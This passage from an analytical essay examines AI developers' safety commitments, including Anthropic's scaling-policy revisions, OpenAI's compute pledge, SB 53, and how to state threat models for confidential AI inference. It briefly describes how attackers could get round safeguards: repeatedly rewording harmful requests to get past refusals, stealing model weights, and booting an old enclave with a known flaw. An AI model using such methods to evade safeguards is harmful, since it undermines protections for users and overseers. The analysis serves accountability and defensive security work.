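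The timing of the new name is harder to defend. "Provably" was the most demanding word in the goal, and Anthropic dropped it after the deadline, in the same update in which it declared the goal met. If Anthropic had made the change in June, readers would have known in advance what standard it planned to apply. Anthropic also did not describe the prototype's method, its error rate or the attacks it withstands, so outsiders can't tell how close the prototype came to meeting the April wording. Anthropic's FlashProve produces cryptographic proofs, but Anthropic did not identify it in the October update as the system running in production.

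### From version 2.2 to version 3.0

The Roadmap replaced something that sounded much more like a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. It required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), as models became more capable. For example, Anthropic would pause training if a model became capable enough to need ASL-3 security before that security was ready. As a last resort, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights.

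Under a footnote in the policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Under the policy's general amendment procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

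Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective February 24, 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place but moved more ambitious safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not follow on its own. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

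Version 3.4, the policy in force since July, still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, and its own protections are weaker. The policy does not require a delay if a close rival has poor safeguards, although the company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

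In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, US politics had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the highest security requirements alone.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in more detail. He argued that a company rarely knows enough to choose good binding commitments years ahead, and that bad ones can force it to spend effort on the wrong precautions. They can also distort its judgement, because a team is under pressure not to find danger if it knows that doing so would halt the company. He thinks ambitious but achievable goals get more done. He stressed that the policy had always allowed revisions, but accepted that readers could easily have seen it as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

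In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for Anthropic to drop a commitment openly than to keep one it would not follow. They liked the Roadmap because it makes the company's plans easier to assess. Their main reservation was that Anthropic sets its goals and judges its own progress, so it is "grading its own homework". They suggested firmer commitments that would burden the company relatively little, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals.

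In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) accused Anthropic of breaking promises. He argued that people had relied on the old policy when deciding how far to support the company, and that the change made Anthropic harder to trust or coordinate with. He credited Anthropic for announcing the change in advance and did not think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he thought a company could be right to break a promise and still owe people an explanation of why it made one it couldn't keep.

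His best evidence is what employees said about the policy. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound Anthropic in advance. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy's conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Hubinger's original comments are public, so readers can judge that explanation for themselves, but Habryka's private conversations are harder to check.

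### Can a company break a statement it is free to revise?

Suppose a friend says, "I'll drive you to the airport on Friday unless I tell you otherwise by Wednesday." She can cancel on Tuesday without breaking her word, but she breaks it if she doesn't turn up on Friday without having told you. A revisable statement binds the speaker until she revises it, and binds her to revise it the way she said she would.

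By this test, Anthropic's change of policy did not break the text of version 2.2. Anthropic published the new version first, and the evidence does not show that it trained a model past a threshold under the old rule and then rewrote the rule to fit. But it used the general amendment procedure instead of the escape clause. The escape clause applied only if a rival was reckless, and Anthropic said in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anyone who had studied the footnote to learn when the company might relax its rules would have had the wrong idea, because the broader amendment procedure was in the paragraph the footnote was attached to.

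A statement gives little assurance about what the speaker will do if she can cancel it at any time and for any reason. Similarly, in contract law, a supplier that "promises" to deliver goods only if it wants to has made an illusory promise, which a court won't enforce. Version 2.2 was firmer than that, because revising it required the board's approval and a public explanation. But those who wanted the company to pause had no say in whether it kept the rule.

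The case against Anthropic is stronger on Scanlon's account, because people can create expectations that go beyond a document's text. If employees knew that critics wanted assurance about pausing, and told those critics to hold the company to its policy, they gave them grounds to expect more than a revisable plan. Austin's point about authority then matters, because an engineer at a party can't commit a company, but a senior employee who helps write the policy and defends it in public comes much closer to doing so. The company also benefited if people joined it or softened their criticism because of what they heard.

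Anthropic's early announcement satisfies the weaker duty to warn people before they suffer further losses from relying on the policy. But it can't make up for a year that someone already spent working for the company because of an assurance. The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is therefore weak if it concerns the policy's text, but considerably stronger if it concerns what the company's representatives told people about the policy.

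The Roadmap avoids much of this problem by stating prominently that Anthropic may depart from it. In a second post on version 3.0, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems right about the goals themselves. But if Anthropic's staff told customers they could count on a particular goal, they would recreate the same problem.

### OpenAI's 20% and the White House accord

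In July 2023, OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The statement contained no disclaimer and no provision for backing out, so it sounds more binding than anything on Anthropic's Roadmap. The announcement also invited researchers to join a new team, and some of them may have relied on the statement.

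But outsiders could not measure progress, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or when the team would receive its portion. The wording also allowed the team's share of total computing power to shrink. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and 1,000 by 2026, it could keep its promise with 20 units, only 2% of the new total, and provide most of them in the fourth year.

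OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, a 2024 Fortune report, cited people familiar with the team who said the team never received close to that amount. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver. OpenAI published no baseline or interim targets, so outsiders had to learn about the shortfall from unnamed sources. Anthropic's softer goals have produced a better public record, because each has a date and the company reports on it.

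Six companies signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

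A signed accord has an advantage over a roadmap because another party can object if a company falls short. That party can also forgive a failure, so the president might excuse the companies when the public wants them held to the accord. Trump's description does not by itself make the accord a promise, because on Searle's account that depends on whether the companies intended to obligate themselves. Signing a document in public is good evidence that they did, although calling it voluntary lets them argue otherwise.

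### When the law gives a statement force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some published statements into legal duties. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

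SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable, but the company may revise it. The company must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Suppose a framework states that an outside evaluator will test every model before release. If the company releases a model without that test in May, it has violated the framework, even if it deletes the sentence in June. If it deletes the sentence before the release, it has probably complied with this part of the law.

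A commitment's legal force depends largely on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, and its scaling policy says that it addresses SB 53's requirements in other documents. The same sentence could therefore create a legal duty in the compliance framework but only a public goal in the scaling policy. thezvi asks whether Anthropic chose the Roadmap's soft wording to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act. He offers no evidence that it did, and the company's stated wish to keep its goals flexible would also explain the wording.

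SB 53 still applies to the Roadmap even though it is outside the framework. The law bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their management of it, wherever they make them, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic would not violate this ban by missing its goal of testing the biological weapons filters, but it might if it claimed to have met the goal while knowing it hadn't.

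Consumer-protection law makes a similar distinction. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Missing a target is not deceptive in itself, but a company that announces a target it does not intend to pursue misrepresents its current plans. Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are hard to challenge because they contain no definite claim.

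The FTC has also acted against a company that revised its own policy. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, told customers that it would not rent out their personal information without consent. It did so anyway, later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this, and applied the new policy to information it already held. In 2004 the FTC charged it with deception and called the retroactive change unfair, and the company settled. The case suggests that a company may not be free to apply a new policy to people who have already handed something over in reliance on the old one. A customer who gave an AI developer her medical records because of a privacy promise would be in that position, but someone who only admired a safety policy would have a much weaker case.

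### Fixing the text and grading the result

Suppose the developer in the running example promises, "For the next year, the model answering you will have passed the outside evaluator's tests."

Disclosure can establish what a developer promised. If the developer publishes the exact wording and puts its hash in a public log, it can't later claim to have promised something easier. Anthropic's archive provides part of this record, since readers can compare the February and July wordings of the Constitution goal. Anthropic maintains the archive itself, so outside copies are a useful check. In July, for example, Anthropic reported that its page had shown a mistaken date of September 15 for one project, and Anthropic's Roadmap as of May 5 (2026) does show that date. The promise should also include the test for success, because people can agree on the wording and still disagree about what a word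 like "provable" means.

Under attestation, an evaluator with enough access could agree with the developer beforehand on what would count as success, then publish its own grade at the deadline. It could also grade an unfinished goal, so the developer couldn't drop the goal without revealing how far it had fallen short. Remote attestations or cryptographic proofs could supply much of the evidence for the promise about tested models. After six months, customers with valid records would know which weights had produced their answers so far.

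None of those records shows what the developer will run in the seventh month. A formal proof can cover every future run of a program, such as one that blocks answers from unapproved weights. But next year the proof would apply only to machines still running that program, so the customer would be relying on the developer not to replace it.

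## How to state a threat model and known weaknesses

Suppose a company that hosts an AI model tells its customers, "Nobody else can read your prompts." A bakery might take this to mean that other customers can't read them, which is probably true. A journalist investigating the company might take it to mean that the company's own staff can't, which is false if administrators can log in to the server that decrypts the prompts. The claim is ambiguous until the company specifies whom "nobody" includes. A threat model does this by listing the adversaries the company claims to protect against and the abilities they might have.

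An adversary's abilities matter as much as its identity. In the running example, the model refused 480 of 500 harmful requests, so 4% got through. Someone who asks once will probably fail, but someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 98% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) if each has an independent 4% chance. Rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure could be much lower. Still, "the model refuses harmful requests" may be a fair description when the adversary asks only once and badly misleading when they can keep rewording the request.

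### How other fields state what they exclude

Documents that define internet protocols must include a section on security, but many authors used to write only that the document did not discuss security. *RFC 3552* (2003), by Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver, requires authors to state which attacks are out of scope and why, which in-scope attacks the protocol resists, and which in-scope attacks still work. A claimant has a motive to leave out the attacks that still work, but without them, readers can't tell whether the author considered an attack and had no answer to it or never thought of it.

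*RFC 3552* also describes a default adversary, who controls the network but has not broken into the computers at either end. This default suits a protocol better than it suits a developer's claim about its own model, because the developer runs one of those computers and is the party the customer suspects.

Cryptographers have had a similar argument about proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the phrase misleads people, partly because a proof covers only the attacks its model describes. For example, researchers had published proofs about the encryption in SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, but in 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson found a way to recover 32 bits of secret text, with about a 1 in 262,000 chance of success per attempt.

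SSH encrypts the length of each message, and the receiver decrypts the length first to find out how much data to wait for. The attackers sent an intercepted block as the start of a new message, then added data in small pieces until the receiver reported an error. The amount of data it had accepted revealed the length it had decrypted, and therefore part of the secret text. The proofs did not cover this attack because they relied on the assumption that each message arrives whole. That assumption was explicit, so other researchers could see what was missing. In 2010 Paterson and Watson published a proof for another of SSH's encryption modes that allowed the adversary to send data in pieces.

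Safety engineers also ask for reasons to doubt the claim. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed that writers of safety cases also record defeaters, reasons the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a transcript in which the model explains how to make nerve gas. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because some of the transcripts may be fake. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but questions whether it supports the claim. For example, if all 500 requests were in English, a pass shows little about requests in Hindi.

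The writers then report how many defeaters they have ruled out, such as eight out of ten, and list the two that remain. They could inflate this score by adding trivial defeaters, but the list of open ones is useful to a reader whatever the total.

### The parts of a complete statement

A complete verification claim, on the model of these precedents, has seven parts:

1. The exact claim, including nearby claims that the developer is not making.
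2. The version of the system and the date, with hashes for the weights, system prompt and software, since a model's name can stay the same while these change.
3. The adversaries that the claim covers and those it excludes, with their access, their resources and the number of attempts they may make. Each exclusion needs a reason.
4. The trust assumptions.
5. The known weaknesses, including attacks that the developer has not been able to stop.
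6. Findings that would show the claim to be false, and where an outsider can report one.
7. The date or event that ends the claim.

The same fact can fit under several of these headings, and some sound much milder than others. Suppose a developer knows that researchers have published a physical attack that works on its chip. It could exclude attackers with physical access to its servers, list "nobody has physically attacked the chip" as a trust assumption, or disclose the published attack. The first two statements are accurate but leave out what the customer most needs to know.

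### How three published statements compare

Companies already publish parts of such statements for private AI services. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (June 2024) gives an overview of the service that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design in which an enclave keeps users' data and the model's weights secret from the company that runs the servers. The *Independent Service Auditor's Assurance Report* (2026), by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, is an outside review of Apple's controls over the provisioning system that brings Private Cloud Compute servers into service.

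| Statement | Adversaries covered | Excluded or left to trust | Weaknesses admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Outsiders, Apple's administrators, and skilled attackers with physical access to a server | No adversary excluded by name; users trust Apple's chips and the software on their phones | An attacker might extract data while a server is processing it |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Anyone who controls everything outside the enclave, including the other parties | Training, backups and links between AI chips; some hardware and software risks, not specified | A long list, from physical attacks to stolen signing keys |
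| Ernst & Young | None by name; general criteria for security, processing integrity and confidentiality | Everything outside the provisioning system; physical security, which three data-centre firms provide | Public reports of this type leave detailed test results to a restricted version |

Chip vendors usually exclude attackers with physical access from their threat models, but Apple includes them and accepts that a skilled one might extract some data. Apple inspects and seals the hardware so that a large attack would be expensive and probably noticed. It also keeps information about the sender out of each request and uses a relay run by another company to hide the phone's network address, so an attacker can't easily steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

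Suppose one server in 1,000 is compromised, and each request goes to a random server. A user who sends 500 requests has a 39% chance that at least one reaches the compromised server, although the attacker could not have picked her in advance. This protection against targeting is valuable, but it is weaker than the overview's opening claim that her data "isn't accessible to anyone other than the user".

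Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an even stronger attacker, who controls every machine and network outside the enclave. But they say "some, but not all" of the risks inherent in the underlying technology may be out of scope, and don't identify which. The technology's risks include physical attacks, flaws planted by a supplier and stolen signing keys. So a hospital can't tell from the paper whether the design is meant to stop a technician from reading the server's memory.

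Short summaries can leave out the threat model. In its announcement of the paper, Irregular described the data and weights inside an enclave as "completely invisible to the outside world", which is hard to reconcile with the risks the paper lists. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) is more careful, explaining that the technology for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the software that separates customers. Anthropic also called the work an early sketch, so neither document shows that Claude already ran this way.

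The word "provider" can also cover different adversaries. *OpenPcc* (2026), which discusses Anthropic's design, distinguishes between a company that runs a model on its own servers, where it can read everything, and a cloud host that might inspect a rented machine's memory or network traffic.

Apple's overview offers less to someone who suspects Apple itself, because Apple designs the chips, signs the server software and writes the phone software that determines which servers to trust. Apple's main answer is publication, in that phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and researchers can inspect that software. Researchers can also work without Apple's help. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the part of the system that runs on phones and opened its non-public interfaces to send their own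 queries.

Ernst & Young's review has the clearest dates, May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026, but a narrow subject. A flaw in Private Cloud Compute that became public in 2026 shows why the subject matters. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, states that an attacker in a privileged network position might be able to leak sensitive information. It lists every release before 5E290.3 as affected. Cyber Security News reports that an attacker could have redirected operating data about AI requests to an outside server, and that Apple paid the researcher who found the flaw $150,000.

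A server with this flaw could still have passed the phone's check, which confirms only that the software is on the public list. The flaw doesn't contradict Ernst & Young's review, which covered how servers enter service, but a customer who had heard only that auditors examined Private Cloud Compute could easily think it does. The catalogue entry is a good example of how to admit a weakness, because it gives the attacker's position, the possible harm, the affected versions and the release that fixed the problem in a few lines.

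In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offered rewards for reports of problems with its security or privacy claims. It also published a security guide with a chapter on how Private Cloud Compute stands up to anticipated attacks.

### Statements that go out of date

ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, dates a major revision of Apple's guide to July 7, 2026. The 2024 overview had five core requirements, while the revised guide names eight principles. The chapter list that ConductAtlas recorded includes a component that handles conversations over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state", so it keeps some information from one request to the next. That may be compatible with Apple's 2024 promise to delete data after answering a request, if the service deletes everything when the conversation ends, but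 customers who rely on the 2024 wording should check whether it still applies.

Outsiders have also asked how long Apple's guarantees will last. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's commentary, says the big question is whether Apple will later use the service to train models. On Apple's developer forum, in *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer cited reports that the service had expanded to Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres and asked whether the guarantees still held. The post does not confirm those reports. If they are right, users need a new statement of the threat model, because the 2024 one assumes servers that Apple built and inspected.

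Attackers can also exploit old versions that a developer's claims no longer cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which the attacker starts an old enclave with a known flaw. If the server that issues decryption keys still accepts that enclave, the attacker can use the flaw to reach the model's weights. A developer that ends a claim about a version should therefore also make its systems reject that version.

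Some claims have to cover a long period from the start. A thief can copy encrypted weights today and wait until somebody breaks the encryption or steals the key, so anyone who claims that the weights are secret has to state how long they will stay secret.

### Who counts as an insider?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a fairly detailed threat model, yet people disagreed about whom it covered. Its ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to protect model weights from theft by most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those who had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access,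 but it did not clearly define "insider".

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their data centres. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a corporate espionage team to take the weights, and that the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The policy covered corporate espionage teams, and he took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so he concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy.

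Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky replied that the scenario was out of scope because sophisticated insiders were excluded, and people at a partner company could also be insiders. Anthropic had added that exclusion on May 14, 2025, and Clinton later cited it too.

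Both readings have some support. The policy listed "internal employees" as a group and then graded insiders by their access, which suggests that insiders are employees. Habryka also said that none of the five to fifteen people he had asked shared Karnofsky's reading, though he chose whom to ask. But security specialists often count a contractor or partner with authorised access as an insider, and Karnofsky cited a US government definition that seemed to support him.

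A second disagreement was about the word "access". Habryka thought the policy's broad definition of a sophisticated insider covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But the policy referred to access to *systems that process* the weights, which a data-centre manager might have without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky later explained that he had meant authorised access, and that he considered partner staff with only physical access to be covered by the standard. He believed Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details.

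That explanation changed the dispute, because those staff's ability to steal the weights affects compliance only if the standard covers them. If it does, compliance depends on whether the protections work, and outsiders had little evidence about that. Habryka inferred the weakness from what he knew of ordinary data centres, and Clinton said he could not discuss particular partnerships. In its post on confidential inference, published that June, Anthropic trusted compute providers to handle physical security, whereas Habryka read the policy as treating them as possible adversaries.

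Karnofsky and Habryka also disagreed about how likely such a theft was. Karnofsky did not expect executives to approve one, while Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A company can reasonably exclude an unlikely attacker from its threat model if it tells people. Habryka thought it would be fine to exclude the major cloud companies, and mainly wanted the policy to state the exclusion. Karnofsky agreed to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

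One sentence could have prevented most of the dispute: "This standard does not cover theft by executives or employees of companies that host our models." The standard's limits still matter because, as Williams and Freund note, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

### Does publishing weaknesses help attackers?

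If a developer withholds a list of weaknesses to avoid helping attackers, only the customers may be left uninformed, because serious attackers may discover the weaknesses by themselves. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed a similar concern in 1883, when he argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can change a key much more easily than a whole system.

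This reasoning works well for exclusions and trust assumptions, since an attacker learns almost nothing from "We do not protect against people with physical access to our servers." It works less well for the exact wording of a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon, because the developer can't replace a model as easily as a key and may have no fix for months. The developer could still publish a general description, for example that its testers got past the filter on 1 attempt in 50, so that customers learn how serious the problem is without seeing the prompt.

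If even a general description would help attackers, the developer can delay publication, show the full list only to some people, or have an outsider review what it withholds.

Delaying publication gives the developer time to fix weaknesses. Apple promised to publish each version of its server software within 90 days of adding it to the public log, or sooner if the relevant updates became available. For up to 90 days, a user may be sending data to software that no outsider has inspected. If it leaks her medical history, publishing the software later won't make that history secret again. The developer can publish a hash commitment to the full list of weaknesses on the first day, so that it can't shorten the list unnoticed before releasing it.

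Tiered disclosure gives more detail to people who agree to keep it secret. Reviews like Ernst & Young's usually work this way. The public gets a short report, and selected readers get a longer one that includes the auditor's tests and their results. A hospital that signs a confidentiality agreement might see the longer report, but its patients can't, and the hospital may not be free to warn them. The public also can't tell how much the short report leaves out unless the company states how many weaknesses it has withheld and how severe they are.

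With outside review, an independent examiner reads everything and reports whether the public version is a fair summary, much as Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to judge the redactions in its Risk Reports. The customer then has to trust the examiner, and she can't apply the withheld information to her own case. For example, an examiner may reasonably call a weakness minor because it affects only people whom a government is targeting, but a customer who is a dissident would consider it serious.

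Developers should publish exclusions and trust assumptions immediately, because customers need them to understand the claim and attackers gain little from them. A developer can reasonably delay disclosing a flaw that it can fix within weeks, if it finalizes the text of its list of known weaknesses in advance. A set delay makes little sense for a weakness with no fix in sight, so the best available option is probably to publish a general description and have outsiders review the details.

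### The running example as a complete statement

"The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed" leaves out most of the seven parts. A developer that rents servers with trusted execution environments could replace it with this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | The weights that produced this answer are the ones the evaluator tested. They refused 480 of 500 listed harmful requests, where 475 was a pass. We make no claim about other requests. |
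| Version and date | The attached record gives hashes of the weights, system prompt and software. The test took place on March 3, 2027, and this answer is from April 10, 2027. |
| Adversaries covered | Intruders on the network, other customers of the cloud company, and our own staff working remotely. |
| Adversaries excluded | Anyone with physical access to the server, because the chip can't reliably resist them. Users who keep rewording a request, because the evaluator tried each request once. |
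| Trust assumptions | The four in the next table. |
| Known weaknesses | Researchers have published a physical attack on this type of chip. All 500 requests were in English. The evaluator needs our permission to test future models. |
| What would show it false | A hash that differs from the one in the evaluator's report, a test run that the report left out, or transcripts with fewer than 475 refusals. |
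| When it lapses | On September 3, 2027, or earlier if any of the hashed files changes or the chipmaker withdraws the chip's certificate. |

The entry about transcripts refers to the original test because a new run could give a different result. If the model's output is sampled at random and it refuses 96% of such requests on average, a new run has roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing fewer than 475 refusals. A single failed rerun would therefore be weak evidence that the developer lied about the original test.

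A customer can now estimate how likely the evidence is to let her down. Suppose she assigns these probabilities:

| Trust assumption | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| The program in the enclave hashes the weights it actually uses | 2% |
| The evaluator ran the test as described and reported every run | 5% |
| Nobody has stolen the chipmaker's signing keys | 1% |
| Nobody with physical access has attacked the server | 10% |

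The support for the claim fails if any of the four assumptions is false. Their chances of being false are 2%, 5%, 1% and 10%, so the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 18%. It would be exactly 18% if no two were ever false together, and any overlap lowers it, so the limit holds however the failures are correlated. The chance is also at least 10%, because the fourth assumption alone is false that often. If the four were independent, it would be about 17%.

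The claim may still be true when its support fails, but the customer has lost her reason to believe it.

The 18% limit depends on a complete list of assumptions and accurate estimates. If the developer left out a fifth assumption with a 15% chance of being false, the limit would be 33%. Relying parties should also use their own estimates. A rival developer who suspects that the company has arranged access to the building might estimate a 60% chance that the fourth assumption is false. The limit would then be 68%, and the attestation would be nearly useless to that rival.

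The sum also shows which improvement would help most. Protecting the signing keys perfectly would lower the customer's limit by one percentage point. Inspecting the server regularly would lower it by seven points, to 11%, if the inspections cut the fourth figure from 10% to 3%.
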